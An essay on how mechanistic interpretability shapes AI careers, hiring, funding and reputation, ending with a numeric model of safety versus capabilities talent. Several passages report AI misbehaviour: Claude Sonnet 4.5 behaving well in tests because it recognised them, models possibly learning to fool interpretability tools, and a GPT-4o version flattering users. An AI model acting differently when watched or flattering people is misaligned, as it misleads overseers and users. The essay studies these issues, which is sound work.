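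Ruth, who has a physics degree and one year of interpretability experience, would struggle to get either of the engineering jobs at Anthropic. She might get the scientist job if her physics background counted as a strong research record. Interpretability experience therefore helps people who apply as researchers, while the field matters to engineers mainly because it created the jobs they apply for.

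These engineers could be a real gain for safety. In an undated recruiting message, Anthropic's team wrote that most of its members came from other fields, such as physics, neuroscience and software engineering. The message was meant to encourage outsiders, so it may have overstated the team's openness to them. But if it is accurate, many of these people might otherwise have stayed out of AI safety, and some out of AI altogether.

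The scientist and research engineer jobs both paid between $315,000 and $560,000 a year, not counting company shares. People in these jobs can be well paid while working on safety, so they have less financial reason to move to pretraining. The salary alone could also attract people who don't much care which team they join.

### What employers say they need

MATS has twice asked employers whom they want to hire. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and others. They sorted researchers into "Connectors", who develop new research ideas, "Iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from each one, and "Amplifiers", who manage people and projects. Safety teams at the large laboratories mostly wanted experienced Iterators, because they had too few people to run their experiments. They also wanted very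 good programmers, because newcomers can easily get lost in a laboratory's enormous codebase.

This seems to favour interpretability, which gives people plenty of practice at experiments. In their post, yams and colleagues named both Nanda and Olah as Iterators. But the interviews didn't compare interpretability with other kinds of experimental work. One co-author guessed in the comments that MATS scholars who worked on evaluation, demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, oversight or control could become strong research engineers. The comment didn't mention interpretability, even though it was a reply to someone on Anthropic's interpretability team.

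That person had written that the team most needed managers, who were hard to find because they had to understand research, enjoy managing people and believe in the team's plans. The author replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, and so might be worth as much as 2.5 to 5 employees.

Senior people were still scarce in late 2025, when MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations had money for junior researchers but nobody to supervise them, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. They gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate directly or to a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, and less to publications.

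In its summary of interviews, MATS Research singled out expertise in areas "like large language model evaluations" as the only technical expertise that helped fellows get research jobs at the laboratories. Interpretability expertise may help just as much, but the interviews provide no evidence of this. The summary also reports impressions rather than hiring counts.

If a shortage of supervisors limits hiring, training more junior interpretability researchers will mostly change who gets the jobs. Suppose a laboratory can supervise four new people and 40 good candidates apply. A 41st candidate might be slightly better than the fourth-best of the others, but the laboratory would still hire four. Training someone who can supervise five more people would let it hire nine. Interpretability's largest effect on hiring may therefore come from the few people who stay long enough to run teams.

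A first interpretability project that mainly teaches someone to run experiments may soon be less useful for getting a job. The employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, because AI would do more of it, and they thought judgement about which research to do would become more valuable. Experienced engineers were already getting more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted bad code without noticing.

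### Google DeepMind's change of approach

Junior researchers also depend on a few senior people's opinions about which projects are worth doing. At the end of November 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains that it was disappointed with both its own and others' progress in reverse-engineering. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into parts that people can label. The team later thought it would have learned much faster by testing whether the tools helped with a specific task.

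The team's main example of what it now wants comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases, because it had become good at recognising tests. A group of five led by Jack Lindsey found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The group found the pattern by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

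Nanda's team can influence junior researchers outside Google DeepMind because it mentors many of them. The team's job advertisement, *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is Hiring for Applied*, says that its close connection to the community, through MATS and otherwise, lets it "reprioritise some of the community's work". A mentor who loses confidence in sparse autoencoders will propose fewer projects on them, and applicants who want that mentor will learn something else.

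The new advice would have changed Ruth's first project. She studied GPT-2 small, which the team now considers too unlike current models to be a good default, though it still accepts projects on that model if there is a convincing case for them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with simple methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. It often advises early-stage researchers to begin with a provisional task instead of pure curiosity, because exploring without a task requires better judgement.

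This change probably makes interpretability less likely to draw people away from neglected safety problems. The team thinks its members' skills carry over to safety problems outside traditional interpretability and wants them to work on the most important of these. A trainee who learns to investigate why a model misbehaves can do useful work on an evaluation team.

But the same trainee may also become more useful to product teams. The new hire in the applied interpretability job would spend about half their time applying known methods to Google DeepMind's models. The team wrote that it would choose projects for safety, not commercial value, and later denied that it had changed course to prove itself useful to Google. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but someone who spends two years getting code to run inside Gemini learns skills that could help product teams, whatever the project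 was for.

One commenter objected that asking how each project will be useful steers people away from the most important discoveries. Younger researchers might give up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence without knowing that people had once aimed for it. Someone replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda's team accepts that undirected curiosity may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to keep following it, but thinks too many people already do because they enjoy it.

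The objection would matter less if junior researchers took advice from many mentors. Another commenter thought the field had spent years on an unpromising approach partly because people worshipped Olah as a genius. If so, the field could make the same mistake by following Nanda too closely.

### Transfers inside a company

To measure transfers, someone would need to know each employee's team in each year and count moves in both directions. Laboratories rarely announce team changes, so the public evidence is mostly about how people could move.

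The clearest example is at Anthropic, which set up a working group in 2024 to look for network designs that are easier to interpret, since some standard components make the analysis harder. The group belonged to both the interpretability and pretraining teams, and its members would sometimes work on projects for either. Anthropic's job advertisements for scientists and engineers also mention the collaboration with pretraining.

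If the group succeeds, future models will be easier to inspect, which is good for safety. But its members also get to know the pretraining team and learn how the company trains its models. This is close to ideal preparation for the move Ruth later made. It isn't clear from Anthropic's description of the group whether any of them made such a move.

Engineers also move from product work into safety work. MATS Research found that laboratories usually choose their own engineers, who already know the company's systems, for jobs that involve building safety methods into products. Interpretability might create more of these jobs as its methods become practical.

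Safety work could therefore gain people overall even if many leave an interpretability team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a 20-person interpretability team moves to capabilities work each year, while 0.2% of the company's 2,000 other technical staff move from capabilities to safety. Safety would lose two people and gain four each year. But if interpretability's methods caused only one of those four moves, the net effect of interpretability would be a loss of one person.

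Moves between employers are easier to trace, because people announce them or list a new employer on their papers:

| Researcher | Earlier employer | Later employer |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Neel Nanda | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | Goodfire |
| Tom McGrath | Google DeepMind | Goodfire |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research | Goodfire |

All five continued to work on interpretability. This is weak evidence that interpretability researchers in general stay in the field, because the people in the table are well known for interpretability. Someone who worked on it for two years and then moved to pretraining would be much less likely to appear. The table shows that a laboratory can lose an interpretability researcher without the safety field losing one. Sharkey and colleagues' review lists Sharkey at Apollo Research, a nonprofit, so in his case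 a company attracted someone from outside the laboratories.

### Making the whole company easier to recruit for

A talented engineer who worries about AI might refuse to work for a company that seemed careless, but accept a pretraining job at one with a famous interpretability team. Asking people why they accepted or refused offers would provide the best evidence of this. A laboratory could also compare its acceptance rates before and after well-known safety researchers joined or left, though other changes during the same period could affect those rates too.

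The available evidence is much weaker. In its job advertisements, Anthropic describes its mission as creating "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems" and lists interpretability alongside GPT-3 among the research its staff did before joining. The company evidently expects this to appeal to applicants, but the advertisements don't show whether it changes anyone's mind.

Even a small effect on hiring could matter. Suppose a company makes 1,000 job offers, and its interpretability team raises the acceptance rate from 60% to 62%. The company gains 20 more employees, which is more than Anthropic's entire interpretability team in April 2024. If all 20 work on capabilities, an interpretability team the size of Anthropic's at that time would have brought in more capabilities staff than it has members.

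However, many of those 20 would otherwise have taken similar jobs at another laboratory. If 18 of them would have, interpretability added only two people to capabilities work and moved the other 18 from one company to another. Those moves are good if the company they join is more careful than its competitors, and bad if strengthening it makes the others hurry. Some critics think laboratories recruit safety researchers partly to improve the laboratories' reputation, but they still have to show that this reputation brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out of capabilities work.

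### Goodfire

Goodfire is an example of interpretability creating a new employer instead of filling jobs at an existing one. The company's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a team that left startups, nonprofits and academic careers to join it. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist and co-founder, had led a research team at Google DeepMind.

Goodfire announced a $50 million Series A less than a year after its founding, with Anthropic among the investors (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). According to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making networks understandable and steerable. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding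 to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026). Nine months later, OpenAI reportedly considered paying at least four times that valuation.

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. It aims to make the transition to artificial general intelligence safe. Its main product is a platform for finding out what a model has learned, changing its behaviour and monitoring it in use. Goodfire has used interpretability during training to halve a language model's hallucinations. It also helped find a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying what a model had learned from biological data.

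It is hard to decide whether a job at Goodfire is safety work. A model that makes things up less often is both more honest and easier to sell. In June 2026 the company published research on detecting whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is clearly useful for safety, and on why larger models learn more, which could interest a pretraining team as much as a safety team. Many of Goodfire's staff probably do safety work if the definition depends on a researcher's main aim, but some of them may not if it depends on what customers do with the product.

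Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* describes a debate among safety researchers about whether using interpretability in training makes it less useful as an independent check. Segerie's worry about models learning to fool such tools applies here. More important for staffing, a researcher at Goodfire can help train a laboratory's models without joining the laboratory, and a count of people who leave safety teams for pretraining would not include that researcher.

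If a laboratory bought Goodfire, the whole staff could become laboratory employees at once. Some might leave, and others might keep doing the same research with better access to leading models. But people who had chosen to work outside the laboratories would have to decide again whether to work for one, with a large financial reason to stay.

### Whether safety-minded people should work at laboratories

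The best argument for having safety-minded people inside laboratories is that they can do work that outsiders cannot. Lindsey's group could examine the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, when finding a problem could still affect what the company did. Anthropic wants its new infrastructure engineer to build an environment where researchers experiment directly on its most advanced models, and few companies would give outsiders such access.

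People who work at a laboratory can also make later safety work easier. At Google DeepMind, Conmy worked on using interpretability methods to prevent fairly ordinary, not especially dangerous violations of the company's policies. The project solved engineering problems that would have slowed every later attempt to use these methods in the company's products. An outside researcher with a better method might still have been unable to get it running there.

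The best argument against laboratories hiring safety staff is that much of their work helps the company sell its models. MATS Research found that staff who add a safety method to a product have to avoid making the model worse at coding or following instructions. That is sensible, since the company wouldn't use the method otherwise, but it means that part of a safety employee's job is protecting the product. Safety staff can also remove problems that would have delayed a release or put off customers, which lets the company move faster.

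The labour argument seems weaker for a small research team than for staff who work on products. A team of seventeen supplies a tiny part of a large laboratory's labour, and most of its work has no immediate commercial use. Product safety jobs help the company more directly, but the company would usually fill them with its own engineers, so one more safety-minded applicant makes less difference to either safety or sales.

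It is harder to know what the laboratory would have done without the safety work. If it would have delayed the model until someone fixed the problem, the work partly helped the company release sooner, whereas if it would have released the model anyway, the work mostly improved safety. Anthropic already had a score of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which a less careful company might have taken as sufficient reason to release it, but Lindsey's group gave Anthropic a reason to look again.

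## Whether its reputation and tools help safety more than capabilities

Conference organisers, at least, now regard interpretability as a respectable part of machine learning. Whether that helps safety depends on what people respect it for. A university department could advertise two jobs as interpretability, one studying why models deceive people and the other studying why some models learn faster than others. Filling the first would strengthen safety research, but filling the second may strengthen capabilities research instead.

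### Signs of acceptance

Mechanistic interpretability has had its own workshop three times at ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, according to *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* by Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), who chaired the latest programme. The 2025 workshop attracted over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third one. ICML (2026) received 247 workshop proposals, including this one, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44.

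The submission figures exaggerate how fast the field is growing. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) welcomed work at any stage, including papers the main conference had already accepted, so some submissions weren't new. The share of single-author papers also rose from 9% to 24%, which accounts for about a quarter of the growth since 2024. Arditi and colleagues ran every submission through a program that detects AI-written text, and the single-author papers scored higher than average. The program assesses only style, so it can't show who did the research. But the chairs, who specialise in the subject, often couldn't tell what an abstract claimed even after reading it three times.

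The number of papers with several authors still grew from about 130 to about 610 in two years. Some of that increase reflects the growth of AI research in general, since the main AI conferences are also growing roughly exponentially.

The number of weak papers makes a workshop submission less useful to someone like Ruth, whose first paper showed an employer that she could carry out a project. If anyone can prompt a coding agent to produce something that looks like a paper, employers will probably rely even more on recommendations from people they know. An acceptance is still some evidence of an applicant's ability, since over 90% of the papers the workshop picked as its best had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-written.

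Sharkey and colleagues' review of open problems is a different sign of acceptance. Its 29 authors came from 19 institutions, and nine of the authors worked at universities. Apollo Research compiled it for the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and warned that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any author or institution. It is therefore better evidence that respected academics are willing to co-author work on the subject than that their universities endorse it.

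Public funding has followed on a modest scale. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University that lets researchers experiment on large models remotely. The following year, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed a programme, led by the defence research agency DARPA, to advance interpretability, control and robustness against attack. One stated reason was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. An official who wants models that the armed forces can trust would probably use more of them if interpretability succeeded.

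### Whether the standing spreads to other safety work

Interpretability and the rest of safety research are both becoming more popular, so it is hard to tell whether one is helping the other. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025) that the workshop was the largest yet, with over 300 people registered. He described an explosion of interest since the first workshop, which was held a few months after ChatGPT's release made more people aware of AI's power and risks. His main evidence that AI is dangerous came from real incidents, tests of models' behaviour and models' written reasoning, so someone persuaded by it didn't need interpretability to take safety seriously.

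The interpretability workshop drew about twice as many people, but the two numbers aren't comparable because many of its attendees were presumably at NeurIPS anyway and could walk in out of curiosity. A more informative measure would be how many people who publish interpretability papers later publish on control, evaluation or other safety problems. If many do, interpretability's reputation is bringing people to the rest of the field.

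Potts gives a reason to expect that interpretability may not help safety more than capabilities. He wants to recruit more of his smartest colleagues into the field, and one of his four suggestions is to "diversify away from AI safety". He still hopes that interpretability will make AI safer in the long run, but in August 2025 he thought most gains in safety had come from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. He also gave other reasons to study networks, such as what they can teach linguists and cognitive scientists.

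His advice might well work. A linguist who studies how a model represents grammar would improve interpretability's reputation, publish in good journals and perhaps never think about safety. This work doesn't harm safety and may produce useful methods, but an estimate shouldn't count the linguist's reputation as a benefit to the safety field.

Another of his suggestions is to produce more concrete improvements to models. Payor's warning about prestige from capabilities researchers applies most clearly here, since they would admire these results. Potts would reply that the best interpretability methods tend to be useful for improving models, so asking the field to avoid such results would also make it worse at interpretability. The disagreement is partly about which improvements count as capabilities work. A method that makes training cheaper plainly does, but a method that stops a model from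 flattering its users is a less clear case, even though it would impress some of the same people.

### What Amodei asks governments to do

Amodei's 2025 essay is a good case to examine because he runs an AI laboratory and uses the promise of interpretability to argue for policies that go well beyond the field.

He proposes a law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He hopes companies would learn from each other and compete to look responsible. He also supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He thinks effective controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend part of it making interpretability reliable before they build the most powerful systems. Without controls, he expects the US and China to reach that point at the same time, so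 neither would dare slow down.

He doesn't want governments to require interpretability tests yet. He thinks the methods are so undeveloped that it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

The first two policies would help safety research as a whole. A company that had to disclose how it tests its models would have to describe its evaluations and safeguards too, and slowing the final stretch of AI development would give researchers on every safety problem more time. But interpretability probably deserves little of the credit. Amodei writes that he has long supported the chip controls because he wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, and he calls all his proposals good ideas in their own right. Interpretability gave him an extra argument for policies he already favoured, and there is no evidence in the essay on whether that argument persuaded anyone else.

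Interpretability's reputation could even reduce support for regulation. An official who expects a reliable "brain scan" for AI within a few years may see less need for strict rules now. Amodei doesn't argue this, and he considers it basically unacceptable to deploy very powerful systems without understanding them. Still, a company that would prefer to avoid mandatory tests can conveniently point to a promising one that nobody can require yet.

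The essay also appeals to competitors' self-interest. Amodei tells them that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions, and that they should invest more in it if they want to prevent this. A rival that took his advice would hire more interpretability researchers, but its managers would judge their work partly by its effect on sales.

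### When a method disappoints

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also wrote that he would bet strongly on it becoming a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Critics can check the field's progress against these public statements. If it falls short, people who supported safety research because of what Amodei wrote may feel misled.

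Sparse autoencoders have already disappointed many of their users. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei credited them with ending a period when researchers could make little sense of how models mix concepts. Anthropic had used them to find more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized commercial model. But the month before the essay, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that detectors built with sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler ones at spotting harmful requests. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

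One critic said that saliency maps (pictures of which parts of an input most affected a model's answer), then studies of single neurons, then sparse autoencoders each attracted great enthusiasm before follow-up work undermined them. The critic argued that capabilities researchers can check an idea against a public benchmark, while nobody has a score for whether an explanation of a network is true. The critic also recalled a study in which researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to an old computer chip and got plausible stories that completely missed how it works. The critic later called the complaint about interpretability a bit harsh and thought sparse autoencoders might still hold some promise.

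The disappointment doesn't seem to have discouraged researchers, since submissions to the workshop more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. A researcher who loses faith in one method can try another, but hospital managers and government officials, who see far fewer results, may be less forgiving.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lack of trust is already holding the field back. It says that developers of medical AI and autonomous systems make little use of the field's findings because nobody can certify that they are valid. It gives the example of two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third paper found that both were partly right, but had used methods too inconsistent for anyone to compare their results.

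Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post failed replications, criticisms and partial results at any time, and where authors can revise their claims. Experts would turn the practices that work into guidelines. The platform would also record which claims depend on which arguments, so that when an argument fails, readers can see which claims are in doubt. This would address the problem with sparse autoencoders, because a negative result would appear next to the claims it undermines instead of in a separate post months later.

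The obstacle is finding people to do the checking, and the workshop already struggles with this. In 2026, the detector flagged some text as AI-written in half of the workshop's reviews, and it flagged 17% of the reviews in full. Among 24 heavily AI-written papers that received both AI-written and human-written reviews, the AI-written reviews gave recommendations 1.38 points higher on average. A platform that depended on such reviews would certify weak work.

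An interpretability failure would do more damage to the rest of safety research if outsiders saw them as the same thing. If other safety research gains little from interpretability's good reputation, it probably won't suffer much from the embarrassments. Institutions that relied on interpretability are an exception. A government that had postponed other safeguards because it expected tools that could read an AI's internal reasoning would have neither the tools nor the safeguards, and might be slow to trust the next proposal from safety researchers.

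A convincing success would do more for the field's credibility than new procedures. Potts complained that he had no safety success story to tell. When OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knew, interpretability played no part in fixing it. A better candidate came soon after Potts wrote, when Lindsey's group examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed.

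### What the tools let a newcomer do

Ruth's first project would have taken much longer if she had needed to write all the software herself. TransformerLens, a free library Nanda created, loads a small public model such as GPT-2 and records what each part computes as the model processes a sentence. She can then replace one part's output with its output from a different sentence, run the rest of the model, and see whether the answer changes. If swapping in a part's output from a sentence about John changes the model's answer from "Mary" to "John", that part probably carries information about the name.

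She would soon want to try this on a model too large for her computer. With nnsight, another free library, she can write a similar experiment for almost any model built with the standard software and send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs it on its own machines and returns the results. She doesn't need her own GPUs.

Neuronpedia is a website that requires no programming. Users can look up a labelled feature that a sparse autoencoder has found in a model, read the passages that activate it most strongly, and judge whether the label fits. They can also strengthen or weaken the feature and see how the model's answers change.

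These tools probably help safety researchers more than they help the largest laboratories. A pretraining group has full access to its own models, plenty of computing power and engineers who can write the software it needs. According to Amodei, Anthropic built its own software for studying language models in 2021, before most of the public tools existed. Students and nonprofits have far fewer alternatives, so they depend more on public tools.

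But capabilities researchers at universities and small companies also lack alternatives. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes how better tools could speed up capabilities work. A developer who could reliably see whether a model had learned a concept would need fewer attempts to teach it. In 2023 this was mostly a possibility, and Hobbhahn and Chan knew of very few capabilities gains that depended on interpreting particular networks. They expected any such gains to grow as the tools became more useful for alignment.

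Usage figures could help settle which effect is larger, but no published count for any of the three tools seems to separate safety uses from capabilities uses. Download counts don't show what people used the tools for. Someone could sample the papers that cite each tool and sort them by aim, using the goals that Sharkey and colleagues list for the field. Monitoring models for dangerous behaviour would count as safety, and improving how models train or run would count as capabilities. Changing a model's behaviour and predicting its abilities would be harder to classify.

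Even a careful count of citing papers would overstate safety's share of a tool's use, because academics and nonprofits publish most of their work and companies publish much less. If 95 of 100 papers that cite TransformerLens were about safety or basic science, a startup could still be using it every day to improve a product without citing it. A survey of engineers who have contributed code or reported bugs would reach some of these users.

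### Why openness might be worth six months

1a3orn argues against secrecy on the grounds that interpretability improves through wide use, an argument mostly about tools like these. 1a3orn compared them to early cars and to PyTorch, the library most researchers use to build networks. Thousands of people improved PyTorch by complaining, adding options, correcting a line of instructions or rewriting whole sections.

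Small improvements add up quickly if each one builds on the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public tool gets 25 improvements of 10% each in five years, while a private tool gets only ten. The public tool ends up almost 11 times as good as it was, and the private one about 2.6 times. Real improvements rarely multiply this neatly, and some only fix what an earlier one broke, but losing most of a tool's users could still slow its progress more than one would expect.

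1a3orn would accept six months of extra capabilities progress in exchange for good public tools. Amodei thinks a lead of one or two years could decide whether interpretability works in time, so six months would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. Openness is worth the lost time if it brings reliable interpretability forward by more than six months. Suppose secret research would take eight years to produce tools that can catch a deceptive model. If open research would take five, the tools would arrive three years sooner, which more than makes up for the six months lost. If open research would take seven years and nine months, the tools would arrive only three months sooner, which is less than the time lost.

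One weakness in this argument is that 1a3orn imagined people looking inside their models to improve them. Most users would therefore ask for features that help them build better models, and the tools would develop in that direction. Some of those features would also help an auditor, since finding out why a model fails at arithmetic and finding out why it lies may need similar software. But thousands of users will improve the features they use, and few of them will be looking for deception.

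Soares is less opposed to openness than his preference for private research suggests. He wrote mainly to keep it acceptable to say that interpretability involves a trade-off, and he acknowledged that the reasons for secrecy might not outweigh those for openness. The case for openness is strongest for general tools like TransformerLens, which improve with use and contain no particular discovery about how to train a model. It is much weaker for a single insight that would make training cheaper, because having thousands of users wouldn't make the insight more useful for safety.

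### Whether Olah's articles taught capabilities researchers to think

Chris Olah's articles, many of them in Distill, are some of the best-known explanations of how neural networks work. If they helped capabilities researchers think more clearly, interpretability research may have advanced capabilities even where nobody used a particular finding.

The commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post who would have wanted to hire Olah argued that his interpretability work was among the most commonly used material in university machine-learning courses, so people clearly thought it made them better engineers. The other side replied that most courses don't try to produce good engineers. For example, they teach proofs that a training method is correct, which an engineer hardly needs. On this view, lecturers choose Olah's articles because the articles are interesting and well presented.

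The sceptic offered an even-money bet that none of Olah's interpretability articles would be among engineers' ten most recommended readings, though they thought the chance of that was about 80%. The believer called the top ten a high bar and wanted two-to-one odds, which would make the bet worth taking for anyone who gave Olah more than a one-in-three chance of making the list.

The two could have agreed on a bet. At two to one, the sceptic expected to win one unit 80% of the time and lose two units 20% of the time, for an average gain of 0.4 units. The believer had offered those terms, so presumably expected to gain too. But neither pursued the bet. The believer wasn't sure the question was worth more effort, and someone would have had to find a fair sample of good engineers and persuade them to answer.

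A survey wouldn't have settled the real disagreement. Engineers might recommend an article because they enjoyed it, or forget one that changed how they think. Practical guides could easily fill the top ten even if Olah had given many engineers their basic picture of a neural network.

A third person asked which articles were supposed to have helped. This person thought that the articles on image recognition hadn't improved image models, and that those on an older kind of language network no longer mattered. A widely read explanation of how networks learn was useful, they said, but a Stanford course had something similar. The person who believed the articles had helped replied that people still used the ideas after the networks became outdated. For example, people often explain how a language model builds complicated concepts out of simple ones by comparing it to an image network that first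 detects edges and then combines them into objects.

The same dispute came up under *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*. One commenter didn't think anyone had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Another was willing to bet against this because Olah's work had been so influential. This bet would be even harder to judge than the first, since the two would have to agree on what counts as major and on what researchers would have thought without reading Olah.

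The clearest example of one of these articles improving models, though narrower than either side's claim, is an early Distill article that Olah co-wrote. It explained why networks that generate images often cover them in a faint checkerboard pattern, and how a small design change prevents it. In the discussion of Olah's views on safety, one contributor called this the best candidate so far for a gain in capabilities from understanding networks. The contributor added that it mostly got models to produce what their designers had intended, rather than raising a score on a standard benchmark.

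## An estimate with numbers

To put a number on interpretability's effect on people, take a fixed group, such as 100 newcomers, and compare the careers they had with the careers they would have had otherwise. Call the difference T, for talent:

T = q·S1 − S0 − (C1 − C0)/r

S1 is the number of people who end up in safety work with interpretability attracting them, and S0 is the number who would have ended up there without it. C1 and C0 are the same counts for capabilities work. The factor q is the value per person of the resulting safety work relative to the safety work it replaces, so q = 0.9 means it is 10% less valuable. The exchange rate r is the number of added capabilities researchers whose harm cancels the benefit of one added safety researcher, so if r = 10, each added capabilities researcher counts as a loss of 0.1. T is therefore measured in ordinary safety researchers. It leaves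 out reputation and tools because nobody has estimated either, even roughly.

The formula also works for one person. Ruth spent three years on safety and three on capabilities. If she would otherwise have written software outside AI, S0 and C0 are both zero. With q = 1, her T is then 3 − 3/r, which is positive if r is above 1. If she would otherwise have spent all six years on evaluation, T is −3 − 3/r, which is negative at any exchange rate.

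### Published exchange rates

Few people have published a value for r. In 2023 MATS guessed that one more median scholar working on safety would offset 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety research had more easy problems left. On those numbers, five capabilities researchers from one cohort would cancel the benefit of at most one safety researcher, and MATS thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce that many.

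In 2026 a commenter from MATS, writing under Bergal's post on training and recruitment, changed the estimate of r to about 100 without giving a reason, though they thought 10 wasn't crazy. In another forum discussion, one person guessed with little confidence that r was above 10, and another suggested starting from the existing ratio of capabilities to safety researchers, which they put at roughly 20 to 1. All of these are guesses, and two come from an organisation that looks better when r is higher.

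The best argument for a high r is that safety is a much smaller field than capabilities. Christiano used himself as an example in *AMA* (2021), a question-and-answer session he held soon after leaving OpenAI's alignment team. He said that he would be a small part of the effort to advance AI even if he worked on it full-time, but that he was a much larger part of the work people would regret not having done if AI advanced faster.

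Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers. One more person adds 0.1% to safety research or 0.01% to capabilities research. If 1% more safety research does as much good as 1% more capabilities research does harm, r is 10. If it does ten times as much good, r is 100, and if it does a tenth as much, r is 1. The sizes of the two fields are fairly easy to estimate, but the relative value of a 1% change in each is not. Christiano added that the comparison holds unless alignment work isn't helping much.

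Someone replied to him that safety researchers may advance capabilities as much as a far larger group of ordinary researchers would. If they are right about AI risk, they are probably also right about some important things that most machine-learning researchers have got wrong. This seems a fair objection to using the *median* capabilities researcher at all, because the people who leave a safety fellowship for a pretraining group don't work on pointless image generation.

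Medians cause a second problem. T divides a number of people by r, which gives the right total only if r is based on averages. Suppose that 99 out of 100 capabilities researchers each do 0.1 units of harm and one does 100 units. The median is 0.1 but the average is 1.1, so an exchange rate of 100 based on the median researcher would be about 9 if based on the average. Safety researchers probably vary widely too, which would push r back up, but nobody seems to know which group varies more.

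Others would dispute that every added safety researcher is a benefit. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues that inspecting and aligning models helps companies turn them into products, and that findings about dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Suppose that a group has 80 safety researchers, 20 of them at laboratories, and that without interpretability it would have had 75, with 10 at laboratories. If each laboratory post does half a unit of harm and every other post does one unit of good, the group's safety work is worth 50 units with interpretability and 60 without it. If every post did one unit of good, as is usually assumed, interpretability would have added 5 units instead of losing 10. A high exchange rate would not answer this objection, because the objection disputes the benefit of the safety jobs themselves.

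### Four illustrative cases

Each of the following cases assumes that 100 people encounter interpretability, and that 80 of them end up in safety work and 10 in capabilities work. The 80 and 10 are similar to what MATS reports about its alumni, though its surveys have gaps. The other inputs are invented because nobody has measured them.

| Case | S0 | C0 | q | T | T is positive when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
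| Diversion from capabilities | 50 | 30 | 1 | 30 + 20/r | Always |
| Displacement | 75 | 2 | 1 | 5 − 8/r | r is above 1.6 |
| Displacement with one exceptional leaver | 75 | 2 | 1 | 5 − 107/r | r is above 21.4 |
| Displacement into less valuable work | 75 | 2 | 0.9 | −3 − 8/r | Never |

In the diversion case, many of the 100 would otherwise have gone into capabilities work, as MATS said of its machine-learning students. Interpretability adds 30 people to safety and keeps 20 out of capabilities, so the exchange rate affects only the size of the benefit.

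In the displacement case, 75 of the 100 would have gone into safety without interpretability. Interpretability adds five people to safety and eight to capabilities. That is still a benefit at any of the published exchange rates.

The exceptional leaver is one of the ten people in capabilities work and does as much to advance AI as 100 median researchers. The ten therefore count as 109 median researchers, compared with 2 without interpretability. T is −5.7 at r = 10 and +3.9 at r = 100. This is the only case where choosing between MATS's older and newer figures changes the sign of T.

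In the last case nobody exceptional leaves, but the 80 people in safety do work that is 10% less valuable than the work it replaces. Their work is as valuable as that of 72 ordinary safety researchers, and the group would have supplied 75 without interpretability, so T is negative even if capabilities researchers do no harm.

Lowering q from 1 to 0.9 lowers the net impact by 8 units. The same reduction would take 80 extra capabilities researchers at r = 10, and 800 at r = 100. In the displacement case, interpretability adds eight people to capabilities work, which lowers the net impact by only 0.8 units at r = 10. Whether the other 80 people would have done better safety work elsewhere can easily matter more, though the debate about whether interpretability contributes to capabilities work has mostly been about people like those eight.

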